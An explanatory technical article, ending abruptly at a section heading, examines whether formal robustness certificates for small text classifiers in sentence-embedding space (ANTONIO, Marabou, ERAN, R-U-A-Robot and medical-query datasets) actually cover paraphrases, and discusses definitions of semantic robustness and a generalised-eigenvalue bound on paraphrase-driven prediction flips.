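# Do robustness certificates in sentence-embedding space guarantee robustness to changes of wording?

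## What is certified when a text classifier is verified in embedding space

A text classifier sorts sentences into classes, such as medical questions and everything else. Many current classifiers use a language model to turn the sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), then a smaller neural network to assign the vector to a class. Robustness certification comes from formal verification, a field in which engineers mathematically prove properties of chips and programs instead of testing a sample of cases. For a neural network, the proof shows that all of the infinitely many points in a region of inputs are assigned to the same class. In text classification those points are vectors, and the proof may or may not carry over to the sentences that the classifier's users care about.

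A chatbot may have to admit to being a machine when someone asks. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) gives one reason to build a detector for this question: under a bill that California passed in 2018, nobody may use a bot that hides being a machine in order to do business with people or sway how they vote. People ask the question in many ways, such as "Are you a robot?", "Am I talking to a real person or just a chatbot?" and "r u an machine". Other sentences use similar words but ask something else, such as "Do you know about robotics?" or "are you a doctor?" A proof is attractive because a developer can test the detector on several thousand phrasings and still not be certain that it will classify the next one correctly.

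The method comes from computer vision. An image is already a vector of pixel values, and nearby vectors are also images with slight noise, so a proof that covers a small ball around a photograph covers many untested images. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023), in *ANTONIO*, pointed out that copying this procedure for text gives "a mathematically sound but pragmatically useless result", because very few vectors correspond to a sentence and the balls small enough for a verifier to handle are unlikely to contain any unseen sentence. ANTONIO is a Python library that draws better-chosen regions around sentences, trains classifiers on them, and writes out the resulting problems in the file formats of the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers. Earlier work had certified text models mainly at the level of single words, and Casadio and colleagues knew of no work that had studied shapes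 in the space of whole-sentence vectors.

Most of the same researchers later published a much longer study, first as a preprint, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), *NLP Verification*, and then in April 2025 as a journal article, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), *NLP verification*. They use "embedding gap" to mean the mismatch between regions of vectors and the meanings those regions are supposed to represent.

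### The encoder, the classifier and the filter

The sentence encoder, written E, maps any string s to a vector E(s) with a fixed number of coordinates, which is 384 for the Sentence-BERT model in ANTONIO. E is a transformer that its developers fine-tuned on a sentence-similarity task to place sentences with similar meanings close together, but it is an assumption that it does so. Most vectors in the space do not correspond to any sentence, and nobody can list the sentences whose vectors lie in a given region.

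The classifier N takes the vector and returns two numbers, one per class, and the class with the larger number is the prediction. The whole system is N(E(s)). In the study by Casadio and colleagues, N has 30 inputs, a layer of 128 units and 2 outputs, for a total of about 4,200 weights and biases. That is tiny by present standards, but most of the difficult processing happens in the encoder, and Casadio and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.6% on the test sentences about robots.

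The verifier examines only N because the encoder is too large. BERT, an early transformer that is small by current standards, has about 110 million parameters. According to Casadio and colleagues, αβ-CROWN, the best performer in the 2024 verification competition, can handle networks with tens of millions. That figure comes from convolutional image networks, so it may not apply to transformers such as the smallest encoder in their study, which has 22 million parameters. The one method for verifying transformers that they discuss in the ANTONIO paper had not gone beyond three layers.

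Because the classifier N is separate from the embedding E, Casadio and colleagues propose to put N in front of a large language model as a filter. When N flags a sentence as a question about identity, a tightly controlled rule-based component replies, and the language model never receives the question. The separation also means that the certificate is about N alone. E only determines where the regions go, so the proof about N remains valid even if E maps two unrelated sentences to the same point.

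### What a verifier proves

A verifier receives the network N, a region S of the embedding space and a class c. It succeeds if it proves that N assigns c to every point of S. For the chatbot, this means proving that the output for "asks about identity" is larger than the output for "something else" at every point in S. Sampling points from S cannot prove this, however many are tested. Verifiability is the percentage of proposed regions on which the verifier succeeds.

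A proof is possible because N is piecewise linear. Each of its 128 hidden units applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs, replacing the sum with zero if it is negative, so the unit is linear on either side of its threshold. Fixing a side for every unit makes the whole network linear, and standard linear programming can then check the claim. There are up to $2^{128}$ combinations of sides, too many to check one by one. Marabou, one of the two main verifiers in the study, searches through them while ruling out large numbers at a time. It is a *complete* verifier, meaning that, given enough time, it either proves the claim or finds a point of S where the claim fails.

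ERAN, the other verifier, is *incomplete*. It replaces each ReLU with a pair of linear bounds and passes the bounds through the network. This produces a set that contains all the outputs that can occur, along with some that can't. If this larger set stays within class c, the proof is sound; otherwise, ERAN gives no verdict.

A toy example shows where the loss of precision comes from. A network that computes max(x, 0) − max(x, 0) + 0.5 for x between −1 and 1 always outputs 0.5. A method that tracks only the range of each term treats the two max terms as if they varied independently between 0 and 1, so it bounds the output between −0.5 and 1.5 and fails to prove that the output is positive. ERAN's bounds are tighter, but they lose precision in a similar way.

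With the same network and the same boxes around questions about robots, Casadio and colleagues certified 1.8% of the boxes using ERAN and 11.7% using Marabou. A low success rate with ERAN may therefore reflect ERAN as much as the classifier. A counterexample from Marabou is a point in S that N misclassifies, and quite possibly no sentence has that vector.

### Drawing the regions

The simplest region is a cube around one embedded sentence. Given a sentence s and a small number ε, the ε-cube contains every vector x with

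$$|x_j - E(s)_j| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for each coordinate } j.$$

Casadio and colleagues call such regions geometric because only the position of the centre depends on language. In 30 dimensions, a cube with ε = 0.05 has sides of length 0.1 and a volume of $10^{-30}$; with ε = 0.005 the volume is $10^{-60}$. The researchers also tried much larger geometric regions. One was a single box around all the positive sentences, which they shrank one side at a time until it held no known negative sentence. Others were boxes around clusters of positive sentences, using 50 to 250 clusters.

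The alternative method alters a sentence in several ways that should preserve its meaning, embeds the original and the altered versions, and draws the smallest axis-aligned box that contains them all. If the versions are $s_0, \dots, s_b$, the box runs in coordinate j from the smallest value of $E(s_i)_j$ to the largest. This box is a semantic region. In the worked example from Casadio and colleagues, the sentence "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and six altered versions give seven points and one box. Repeating this for every positive sentence gives 3,400 boxes.

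The alterations, or perturbations, affect characters, words or whole sentences. Some change a character, as in "Are you a robt?" or "Are you a ronot?" Others drop, repeat or reorder words, change the tense or number of a verb, or add a negation. To alter whole sentences, the researchers used Polyjuice, a language model built on GPT-2, and Vicuna, an open-source chatbot that they prompted to rephrase each sentence five times.

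A box fits loosely around seven points. The tightest convex shape around them is their convex hull, but the computation needed to find a hull grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and boxes are the only shape that every verifier accepts. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so their hull has no volume in a 30-dimensional space. The box will normally extend in all 30 dimensions, and it has $2^{30}$ corners, about a billion, of which at most seven could be vectors of the sentences it encloses.

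Rotation trims some of this. Suppose two points lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The box around them is a square of area 1. Turn the axes by 45 degrees and both points lie on a single axis, so the box collapses to a line. Casadio and colleagues do the equivalent with a singular value decomposition, $X = U\Sigma V^*$, where each row of the matrix X is one embedded sentence. Multiplying X by V lines up the directions in which the sentences vary most with the coordinate axes. (Strictly, the data turn and the box stays parallel to the axes.)

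After the rotation, ANTONIO uses principal component analysis to reduce the number of dimensions, keeping the directions of greatest variance and discarding the others. This speeds up training and verification and helps verifiers over-approximate less. But if the encoder produces 384 coordinates and N has 30 inputs, the reduction discards 354 dimensions. Two sentences whose embeddings differ only along the discarded directions become the same point, so no classifier that takes the reduced vector as input can separate them. The certificates' "embedding space" is this reduced space, so when this report discusses regions or proofs, E(s) means the vector after rotation and reduction.

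### Two sets of sentences

The R-U-A-Robot dataset contains 6,800 utterances. Gros and colleagues labelled 2,720 of them positive, meaning the system should clearly reply that it is not human, 3,400 negative, and 680 ambiguous. All the positive ones come from a grammar, a set of rules that assembles sentences from interchangeable parts. The researchers wrote the first version by hand and expanded it with phrasings from 34 survey respondents. The grammar can generate more than 100,000 distinct strings, but after several thousand, most new strings are misspellings or small edits of earlier ones.

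That is still far from everything people might type. Gros and colleagues used the grammar itself as a classifier on 370 new utterances from 31 crowd workers, and it recognised 47.6% of the positive ones. The survey asked for creative phrasings, so those of everyday users might be easier to recognise, but the figure is a reason for caution about any test set whose sentences come from the same rules as the training set.

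The labels also depend heavily on judgement. "Are you a nice person?" is positive. "Are you a nice robot?" is ambiguous, because the user may already know they are talking to a robot and be asking whether it is nice. "Do you have feelings?" is negative, because merely saying "I am not human" would not answer it. Casadio and colleagues merged the ambiguous class into the positive one because they preferred a filter that discloses too often to one that misses a question. This gives 3,400 sentences in each class.

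Their second dataset is a medical safety set that Abercrombie and Rieser published in 2022. It has 2,917 queries from Reddit forums such as r/AskDocs, of which 1,417 are medical and 1,500 are not. An operator may want a chatbot to refuse medical questions, so the classifier has to spot them. The original labels grade the medical queries by risk, but Casadio and colleagues treat them all as one class. The two datasets pose rather different problems, because the positive sentences about robots are more or less one question in many wordings, while the medical queries cover many topics and sometimes lack a verb ("peritonsillar abscess drainage aftercare.. please help").

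### Same meaning, same label

The chatbot's operator wants semantic robustness, which is a requirement on sentences rather than vectors. A system is semantically robust if N(E(s)) and N(E(t)) give the same class whenever sentences s and t mean the same thing.

The term "semantic robustness" also has a different meaning in the literature. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) call a model semantically robust to a linguistic rule, such as one that negates a sentence, if its expected performance on the sentences the rule generates is at most a small tolerance τ below its ordinary performance. The rule may reverse the meaning, for example by changing "the movie was good" to "the movie was not good", and a robust model then has to change its answer.

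Preserving a sentence's meaning is also a stricter condition than preserving its label, the class it correctly belongs to. "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a human?" are different questions with opposite answers, but both call for disclosure. Casadio and colleagues rephrase "How long will I be contagious?" as "How many years will I be contagious?", which adds the assumption that the answer is a number of years, though both questions are plainly medical. Whether negation preserves the label depends on the task. Casadio and colleagues kept negation in the set of perturbations for R-U-A-Robot because "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still a question about identity. They left it out for the medical queries, where changing "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee" would put the label in doubt.

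A filter's job is to assign the right label, but changes that preserve the label have no natural limit. Any positive sentence can be changed into any other without changing the label, so a system that classifies one positive sentence correctly and is robust to all such changes has perfect recall on the whole class. Holding the meaning fixed makes it possible to speak of robustness around a particular sentence, and a certified region is an attempt to enclose that sentence's paraphrases.

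A correct proof about a region of embedding space can still fail to show that a classifier is robust to rewording. The region may contain no sentence except the one it was built around, in which case the certificate shows no more than a test of that sentence would. It may contain new sentences but miss paraphrases. A box around misspellings of "Are you a robot?" could include many other misspellings while "Am I speaking with a person?" lies far outside it and is not covered by the certificate. The region may also include sentences that mean something else. Asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", an example that Casadio and colleagues use to illustrate the danger. If the vector of that second sentence fell inside a region certified for questions about identity, the certificate would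 guarantee that the chatbot wrongly responds to a question about enjoying conversation by saying it is a machine.

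## What follows, and what does not, from a region to a meaning

Let M(s) be the set of all sentences that mean the same as s. Let S be a region that contains E(s), and suppose a verifier has proved that N gives class c at every point of S. The chatbot's operator wants N(E(t)) = c for every t in M(s). That follows from the proof if one further condition holds:

$$E(t) \in S \quad \text{for every } t \in M(s).$$

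The vector of any paraphrase t lies in S by assumption, and N gives c everywhere in S, so N(E(t)) = c. The difficult part is establishing that assumption, because a verifier that examines only N cannot check it, and people can check it only for the paraphrases they think of. The argument for semantic robustness therefore combines a theorem about N with an empirical assumption about E, and the conclusion is no more certain than the assumption.

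The condition is sufficient but not necessary. N may well give class c to paraphrases that lie far outside S, but the certificate does not cover them. S can also be made up of several regions certified for the same class, as long as every paraphrase falls into at least one of them. If only some paraphrases do, the certificates still give a lower bound on the share that receive class c. For example, if 40% of the phrasings people actually type land in certified regions, the system gives class c to somewhere between 40% and 100% of all the phrasings they type.

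Now suppose that S also contains the vector of a sentence u whose correct class is not c. The same reasoning applies: E(u) lies in S, so N(E(u)) = c, which is wrong. The certificate is then a proof that the system misclassifies u. (A sentence with a different meaning but the same correct class, such as "Are you a human?", does no damage.)

The contrapositive is perhaps more useful in practice. If N classifies u correctly, no verifier can certify S for class c, because N does not assign c to every point in S. A low certification rate may therefore come from badly drawn regions, even when the classifier is right.

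This causes trouble for one of the repairs that Casadio and colleagues use. To remove a known negative sentence from a box, their algorithm moves one face of the box just past the sentence's vector, choosing the face whose move excludes the fewest positive sentences. They warn in a footnote that altered versions of the unwanted sentence may remain inside, and that the box is then impossible to verify if N classifies them correctly. The problem seems to go further. N is continuous, so if it classifies the excluded sentence as negative by any real margin, it also classifies points very close to that sentence as negative. The last sentence that the algorithm excludes always has such points just inside the new face, so a verifier can certify the box only if N misclassifies that sentence or very nearly does.

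### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an encoder maps sentences to points $(x_1, x_2)$ in the plane, with coordinates invented for this example. Compare two linear classifiers with scores $f(x) = x_2 - x_1 + 0.3$ and $g(x) = x_1 + x_2 - 0.3$, where a positive score means "asks about identity".

| Sentence | Vector | Asks about identity? | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are you a robot? | (0.2, 0.2) | yes | 0.3 | 0.1 |
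| Are you a robt? | (0.3, 0.2) | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| r u a robot | (0.2, 0.3) | yes | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Am I talking to a machine? | (0.8, 0.9) | yes | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Do you know about robotics? | (0.7, 0.3) | no | −0.1 | 0.7 |

A linear score reaches its minimum over a box at one of the corners, so this example can be verified by hand. The box around the first three sentences runs from 0.2 to 0.3 in both coordinates. The lowest value of f in this box is 0.2, at the corner (0.3, 0.2), so the box is certified for f. The certificate covers every misspelling whose embedding lies in the box, but it does not cover "Am I talking to a machine?", although f classifies that sentence correctly too.

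To cover it, we can draw the box around all four positive sentences, from 0.2 to 0.8 horizontally and from 0.2 to 0.9 vertically. The score f is −0.3 at the corner (0.8, 0.2), so certification fails, even though f classifies all five sentences correctly. It fails because the box also contains the question about robotics, which f correctly rejects.

The classifier g does better by the verifier's standard. Its lowest score over the large box is 0.1, so the box is certified. All four positive sentences lie inside the box, so g is provably robust across them. But g also provably misclassifies "Do you know about robotics?". Someone who compared the two classifiers by the share of large boxes certified would choose g, even though it is the one that makes an error.

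Two other shapes would work for f. One is the convex hull of the four positive points, which excludes the robotics question and throughout which f is at least 0.2. The other is a pair of boxes, the small one and a second that runs from 0.7 to 0.9 horizontally and from 0.8 to 1.0 vertically. But a hull takes too much computation in 30 dimensions, and whoever draws the second box must already know that people ask "Am I talking to a machine?".

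### Definitions for texts made of words

The distinction between points and texts is older than sentence-level certificates. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska drew it for word embeddings, in which each word has its own vector of d numbers and a text of l words becomes one long vector x of ld numbers. Write f now for the whole classifier. It has *local continuous robustness* at x, with radius ε, if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon,$$

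where $\|\cdot\|_p$ is some chosen measure of distance. If the measure is the largest difference in any coordinate, this is exactly what a verifier proves on an ε-cube. *Local discrete robustness* uses the same equation but restricts x′ to the points of the ball that spell out a text, meaning that each of the l word vectors belongs to a word in the vocabulary.

Their first proposition is that continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, but the converse is generally false. The implication holds because the texts in the ball are a subset of its points. A counterexample to the converse has three one-word texts whose vectors are the single numbers 0, 0.4 and 1. A classifier that gives class c everywhere except between 0.6 and 0.61 gives all three words class c, so around 0 with radius 1 it has discrete robustness but not continuous robustness.

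Both properties concern only the replacement of words by other words, which leaves out most paraphrases. A model that is robust around "the movie was good" will also classify "the film was nice" correctly, but the result does not extend to "an enjoyable thriller". Without padding, a text of three words and a text of four have vectors of different lengths. A sentence encoder removes that obstacle by giving every sentence a vector in one common space, so a region can in principle contain a paraphrase that shares no words with the original.

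*Local semantic robustness*, the third definition, puts the earlier condition on average performance in formal terms. It relies on an oracle, an idealised judge that always solves the task correctly and rejects any text the task does not apply to, such as a recipe for mushroom risotto submitted as a film review. The linguistic rule R turns a text s into a set S′ of new texts, none of which the oracle rejects. If p is the model's ordinary performance on the task and p′ its performance on texts from S′, the model is semantically robust for R and s when

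$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim S'}[\,p'\,] \ge p - \tau$$

for a small tolerance τ.

This definition differs from invariance to paraphrase in two ways. First, the left-hand side is an average, so a model can fail on some of the generated texts and still qualify, whereas a single failure anywhere in S rules out a certificate. Second, a rule can reverse the correct answer. For example, a sentiment model that ignores the word "not" is perfectly invariant to its insertion but would do badly on this definition.

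The second proposition is that local semantic robustness can be reduced to the discrete kind but not to the continuous kind. The proof goes through the choice of rule. Someone can write a rule that generates exactly the word substitutions inside a given ball, which makes discrete robustness a special case of the semantic definition. No rule can generate the other points of the ball, because rules operate on words and almost every point in the ball corresponds to no text. (The first half needs some care: an average matches a requirement on every text only if p = 1 and τ = 0. Otherwise the semantic version is weaker.)

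The proposition shows that the definitions apply to different objects. It does not show that a continuous proof is uninformative about texts, and the first proposition implies that it is informative about texts inside the ball. The difficulty is mostly with texts outside the ball. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska found that models trained for continuous robustness generally handled negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm no better than ordinary models. *When to Trust AI* (2023) cites this result in support of a semantic notion of robustness.

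### Is the continuous property ill-posed?

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska make a stronger claim, that local continuous robustness is in general "an ill-posed property" for language. They argue that a classifier may misclassify a small patch of vectors that correspond to no word. The verifier has to treat these errors like any others, so the certified region cannot extend past the patch to cover real words on the far side. In the one-dimensional example, the largest interval around 0 that a verifier can certify stops at 0.6. It excludes the word at 1 because the classifier fails between 0.6 and 0.61, where there are no words.

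Continuous robustness is better described as conservative than as "ill-posed". Mathematicians normally call a problem ill-posed if it has no solution, more than one, or a solution that changes drastically when the data change slightly. For a given classifier, point and radius, continuous robustness has a definite answer. The requirement is stronger than it needs to be, so some proofs fail even though every text in the region is safe, but a proof that succeeds holds for every text in the region.

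One good reason to accept this drawback is that a single proof over a continuous region can cover many texts at once. A ten-word sentence in which each word has five acceptable substitutes has $6^{10}$ variants, about 60 million, and one proof can cover them all. The reason is stronger for a sentence encoder. With word vectors, a program can in principle find every text in a ball, because the vocabulary is a finite list. There is no such list of sentences, so only a proof about the whole box can cover the unknown ones inside it.

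The loss from conservatism also depends on the shape of the regions. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that a non-convex region could bend around the bad patch, but that such regions take a lot of computation and practitioners do not use them. A collection of ordinary boxes can partly replace such a region. In the example, one interval on each side of the gap covers all three words. In 30 dimensions, this could take a very large number of boxes, and somebody has to know where to put them.

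Another of their observations is more serious, and the appeal to conservatism does not answer it. Word embeddings tend to place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, so "good" and "bad" can be neighbours. If a ball around "the movie was good" contains "the movie was bad", continuous robustness requires the same answer for both. That requirement is wrong, not just too strict, and a successful proof would show that the model answers at least one of the sentences wrongly. This is the second containment problem at the level of words. Discrete robustness, which considers only points that correspond to text, has the same problem because both sentences are real texts and the embedding has put them too close together.

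A developer who trains a classifier to pass verification risks both problems. Training on regions that contain no text wastes effort, and forcing the classifier to put "good" and "bad" in the same class makes it worse.

### Distance in thirty dimensions

People tend to picture an ε-cube as the set of things within ε of its centre. In 30 dimensions that picture is badly off. With ε = 0.05, the centre of each face is 0.05 from the centre of the cube, but the distance to a corner is

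$$0.05 \times \sqrt{30} \approx 0.27.$$

The cube's corners are more than five times as far from its centre as its faces are. A point chosen at random from the cube is typically about 0.16 from the centre, roughly three times the distance to a face. The points within 0.05 of the centre form the largest ball that fits inside the cube, and this ball takes up about two parts in $10^{14}$ of the cube's volume.

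So membership of the cube is a poor guide to closeness. A sentence whose vector differs from E(s) by 0.06 along a single coordinate is outside. One that differs by 0.05 in every coordinate is inside, at more than four times the distance. If closeness under the encoder tracks meaning at all, the cube leaves out some of the likelier paraphrases and admits less likely ones. (How far apart paraphrases really lie is a matter for measurement.)

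The choice of axes also affects which sentences fall inside the cube. A displacement of length 0.1 spread evenly over 30 coordinates changes each by only 0.018, which is well within the cube. If the axes are rotated so that the same displacement lies along one of them, that coordinate changes by the full 0.1 and the sentence falls outside. The rotation that Casadio and colleagues use to tighten their boxes could therefore be unhelpful for a fixed-size cube. If the differences between paraphrases follow the directions of greatest variation, the rotation concentrates them in a few coordinates, where they are most likely to exceed ε.

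By contrast, projecting vectors into fewer dimensions can bring two of them closer together, or even merge them, but never pushes them further apart. A box in the reduced space corresponds to a region of the encoder's original 384-dimensional space that is bounded in 30 directions and unbounded in the other 354. A sentence can therefore lie inside a box of width 0.1 even if the encoder placed it far from the sentence at the centre.

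Reducing the dimension of the embeddings makes it easier for a region to contain paraphrases, but also sentences from the wrong class. The reduction keeps the directions of greatest variance, which may not be the ones that matter for the label. If the difference between two kinds of question shows up in few of the sentences used to fit the reduction, it contributes little variance and may be discarded. No verifier can detect this loss, because the verifier starts from the reduced vectors.

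### Two encoders that disagree

Whether a region contains the paraphrases of s depends on how far rewording can move E(s). In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) derive an answer for small changes. They study how attackers can fool classifiers of financial sentiment with paraphrases that appear harmless under a second, stronger encoder, but the quantity they calculate is also the one required for the first containment condition.

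They replace M(s), which nobody can list, with something computable. They use a reference encoder P, whose vectors all have length 1, alongside the target encoder E, which feeds the classifier. A sentence t counts as a paraphrase of s if $\|P(t) - P(s)\| \le \eta$, where η is called the budget. They then ask how large $\|E(t) - E(s)\|$ can become among all such t. P can also misrepresent meaning, and any sentence it wrongly places near s still counts as a paraphrase.

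Sentences are discrete, so neither encoder has a derivative with respect to them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore assume that q numbers, $u = (u_1, \dots, u_q)$, describe small changes to s, with u = 0 for s itself, and that both encoders respond smoothly to u. They are explicit that this is a local approximation and that they do not claim that paraphrases really form a smooth surface. Let $J_E$ and $J_P$ be the Jacobians at u = 0, the matrices that record how fast each coordinate of each encoder's output changes with each component of u. Then, for small u,

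$$\|E(u) - E(0)\|^2 \approx u^\top A u, \qquad \|P(u) - P(0)\|^2 \approx u^\top B u,$$

with $A = J_E^\top J_E$ and $B = J_P^\top J_P$. The task is to maximise $u^\top A u$ subject to $u^\top B u \le \eta^2$. At the maximum, the direction u satisfies

$$A u = \lambda B u,$$

which is a generalised eigenvalue problem. Its largest solution λ is the greatest possible ratio of squared movement in the target to squared movement in the reference, and the largest shift in the target is $\eta\sqrt{\lambda}$.

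Suppose, for example, that there are two ways to alter a sentence. One unit of the first moves the target by 2 and the reference by 1. One unit of the second moves the target by 1 and the reference by only 0.1. The ratios of the squares are 4 and 100, and λ is the larger, 100. With a budget of 0.1 on the reference's movement, the first kind of change can move the target by 0.2, while the second can move it by 1. The second kind moves the target less per unit, but it moves the reference so little that ten times as much of it fits within the budget.

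In this linear model, the first containment condition can be checked by calculation. Every sentence in the budget lies within $\eta\sqrt{\lambda}$ of E(s), so an ε-cube contains them all if $\eta\sqrt{\lambda} \le \epsilon$. If $\eta\sqrt{\lambda}$ exceeds the distance from E(s) to a corner, the cube does not contain them all. For the cube above, these thresholds are 0.05 and 0.27. Between them, whether the cube contains every sentence depends on the direction of the shift.

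If some change moves the target without moving the reference, λ is infinite and the problem is ill-posed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari drop such directions or add a small constant to the diagonal of B, which gives a finite answer that depends partly on that choice.

To find out whether the shift changes the prediction, they consider a classifier that applies a single linear score, $w^\top E(s) + b$ with w of length 1, to the target's output. Let γ be the distance from E(s) to the decision boundary. In the linear model, a paraphrase within the budget can flip the prediction exactly when

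$$\eta\sqrt{\Sigma} > \gamma, \qquad \Sigma = w^\top J_E B^{-1} J_E^\top w.$$

Σ measures only movement towards or away from the boundary, so it is never larger than λ. Therefore no flip is possible if $\eta\sqrt{\lambda} \le \gamma$. This test is a certificate of sorts, but it is conservative. In the small case above, suppose that γ = 0.5 and that only the first kind of change moves the score. The score can then move by at most 0.2, so no flip is possible, but $\eta\sqrt{\lambda}$ is 1 and the test is inconclusive.

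Their experiment compared the two quantities for FinBERT, a classifier of financial sentiment, with a Sentence-BERT model as the reference. They described small changes in two ways, by blending each word piece with others from the vocabulary and by interpolating between generated paraphrases (about 35 for a typical sentence). The median ratio of λ to Σ was roughly 110 with the blended word pieces and 30 with the paraphrases. Bounds based on λ were valid but close to vacuous over most of the range of budgets.

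The linear assumption is the bigger worry. With blended words, the linear approximation tracked the true movement of the score up to a budget of about 0.03. With generated paraphrases, no candidate came within a budget of about 0.25. These figures are not strictly comparable because they come from different constructions, but they suggest that the approximation is accurate for changes much smaller than any actual rewording, such as replacing "Are you a robot?" with "Am I talking to a machine?". Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari bound the approximation's error, but the bound grows with the square of the budget and applies to the smooth model rather than to the sentences.

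The model seems able to rank sentences by how vulnerable they are. The predicted budget for a flip separated sentences with a successful paraphrase from those without one at an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and its rank correlation with the smallest budget that actually produced a flip was 0.58. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because the local model was built from the same paraphrases that produced the flips. The predicted budget was also lower than the real one for every sentence, which is close to automatic because each paraphrase is one of the points available to the linear model.

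### Why a failed search is not a certificate

An obvious alternative to the geometric approach is to generate paraphrases and test them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the evidence from such a search is asymmetric. A single paraphrase that stays within the budget and flips the prediction proves that the prediction is not robust within that budget, and this proof doesn't need a linear model. If none of the K candidates flips the prediction, we know only that those K don't.

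Testing a paraphrase search on more sentences does not rule out paraphrases that the search misses. Suppose the search finds no paraphrase that flips the prediction for any of 190 independently drawn sentences. We can then be 95% confident that the same search would succeed on fewer than about 1.6% of sentences from the same source. However, the share of sentences that some paraphrase could flip might be far higher.

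A failed search provably certifies robustness within a smaller budget if the candidates are dense enough. Suppose that every point within a budget of η − δ has a candidate within δ of it, as measured by the reference encoder. If no candidate flips the prediction, then under the linear model no flip is possible for budgets up to η − 2δ. If δ is a tenth of η, the search certifies 80% of the original budget.

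This requires an impractical number of candidates unless q is very small. A comparison of volumes shows that covering the smaller ball at that density takes at least $9^q$ candidates, which is 81 for q = 2 and about $3 \times 10^{30}$ for q = 32, one of the values in their experiments. They also prove that random sampling achieves the required density with high probability if it draws enough candidates, but the proof assumes a sampler that can reach every part of the ball, and no program that outputs sentences can do that.

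In theory, the search can be narrowed to one direction, because a fixed linear classifier has a single worst direction and closely spaced candidates along that line are enough. But few of the generated paraphrases fell near the line. The largest gap between neighbouring candidates along it typically spanned about 83% of the budget, even at the larger budgets. A search through all the retained paraphrases flipped the prediction for about 39% of sentences within the budgets tested, while the linear model predicted about 97%. Part of the difference is vulnerability that the search missed, and part arises because the linear model overestimates vulnerability by allowing combinations of changes that perhaps no sentence can express. The experiment does not show how much each contributes.

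## How much unseen text the certified regions contain

A search through paraphrases tests a classifier on a finite list of sentences. A certified region offers more than such a list only if it contains sentences that are not on the list. Nobody can count those sentences, so Casadio and colleagues estimate their share. They use a program to alter known sentences in many ways, embed the results with the encoder, and count how many land inside the regions.

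### Verifiability and generalisability

Suppose someone proposes regions $S_1, \dots, S_l$, each meant for one class. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the verifier certifies $S_i$ for its class, and 0 if it doesn't. Verifiability is then

$$W = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} v_i.$$

Generalisability needs a finite test set T of embedded sentences that ought to fall inside the regions. It is the share of T that lies in at least one of them:

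$$G = \frac{|T \cap (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_l)|}{|T|}.$$

If a verifier certifies 9 of 10 regions and the 10 regions contain 6 of 200 test vectors, verifiability is 90% and generalisability is 3%. A test vector counts towards generalisability even if it is in a region drawn around some other sentence.

Either measure is easy to maximise alone. A region that fills the whole space contains every test vector. If every region is a single point, verifiability equals the classifier's accuracy on those points. A classifier that labelled every input "asks about identity" would also have a verifiability of 100%, because Casadio and colleagues verify only regions meant for the positive class.

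The two measures conflict partly for logical reasons. If S lies inside S′, any proof about S′ is also a proof about S, and any sentence in S is also in S′. Enlarging the cubes around a fixed set of sentences therefore cannot reduce generalisability or increase the number of cubes for which a proof exists. Experiments can only measure how steep this trade-off is. When regions have different shapes, neither needs to contain the other, so one may be better on both measures.

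### The regions and the test sentences

The main experiments use the Sentence-BERT encoder, the reduction to 30 dimensions and the small classifier with 128 hidden units. This classifier has a test accuracy of 94.49% on the medical queries, slightly higher than on the questions about robots. Casadio and colleagues repeated every experiment five times.

They drew one region around each positive training sentence and report 3,400 regions for R-U-A-Robot and 989 for the medical set. The 3,400 is probably a mistake, because the total volume they report for the R-U-A-Robot regions is 2,890 times the average, which implies 2,890 regions. That is 85% of 3,400, which suggests that they used only the training portion of the positive sentences.

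For the test set, they altered the same sentences again. They describe applying each type of perturbation four times in random places. R-U-A-Robot has eleven types, five that change characters and six that change words. The medical set's list also includes rewrites by Polyjuice. The totals are 144,500 altered sentences for R-U-A-Robot and 11,209 for the medical set.

"Unseen" here means a new alteration of a sentence that already has a region around it. The R-U-A-Robot test set contains no rephrasings of the question, so its results concern only misspellings and small changes of wording.

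### Small cubes, large cubes and clusters

With ε = 0.005, ERAN certified 88.67% of the cubes around questions about robots and 97.86% of those around medical queries. These cubes contain 2,821 of the 144,500 altered R-U-A-Robot sentences (1.95%), just under one per training sentence, and 10 of the 11,209 sentences on the medical set (0.09%). Certifying such a cube therefore adds almost nothing to testing the sentence at its centre.

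Cubes with ε = 0.05, ten times as wide, contain 38.47% of the altered R-U-A-Robot sentences and 28.49% of the medical ones. (Casadio and colleagues give these cubes a generalisability of up to 48% in their running text, but the preprint's results table has 38.47%.) A much smaller share of these larger cubes could be verified. Marabou certified 1.79% of them on R-U-A-Robot and 37.96% on the medical set, while ERAN certified none on R-U-A-Robot and 5% on the medical set.

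Even larger regions were rarely or never certified. The single box around all positive sentences, after the shrinking step that removes known negatives, contains 50.91% of the altered sentences on R-U-A-Robot and 37.13% on the medical set, but ERAN could not certify it for either. The box misses so many altered sentences because the shrinking step also cuts away many positive sentences. Of the boxes around 50 to 250 clusters, at most 1.33% were certified on R-U-A-Robot and 4.08% on the medical set.

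The two datasets probably differ so much because of their negative sentences. In R-U-A-Robot, many negatives look like positives ("are you a doctor?"), so the decision boundary has to pass close to the positives, and a cube of a given size is more likely to cross it. In the medical dataset, the negatives are posts about non-medical topics, which should be easier to keep far from the positives.

These results show little more than the two ends of the trade-off for cubes. Casadio and colleagues report no cube with ε between 0.005 and 0.05, although those two sizes differ in volume by 30 orders of magnitude. A cube with ε = 0.02 might have been a reasonable compromise, so the comparison with other shapes may make cubes look worse than they are.

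### Boxes around altered sentences

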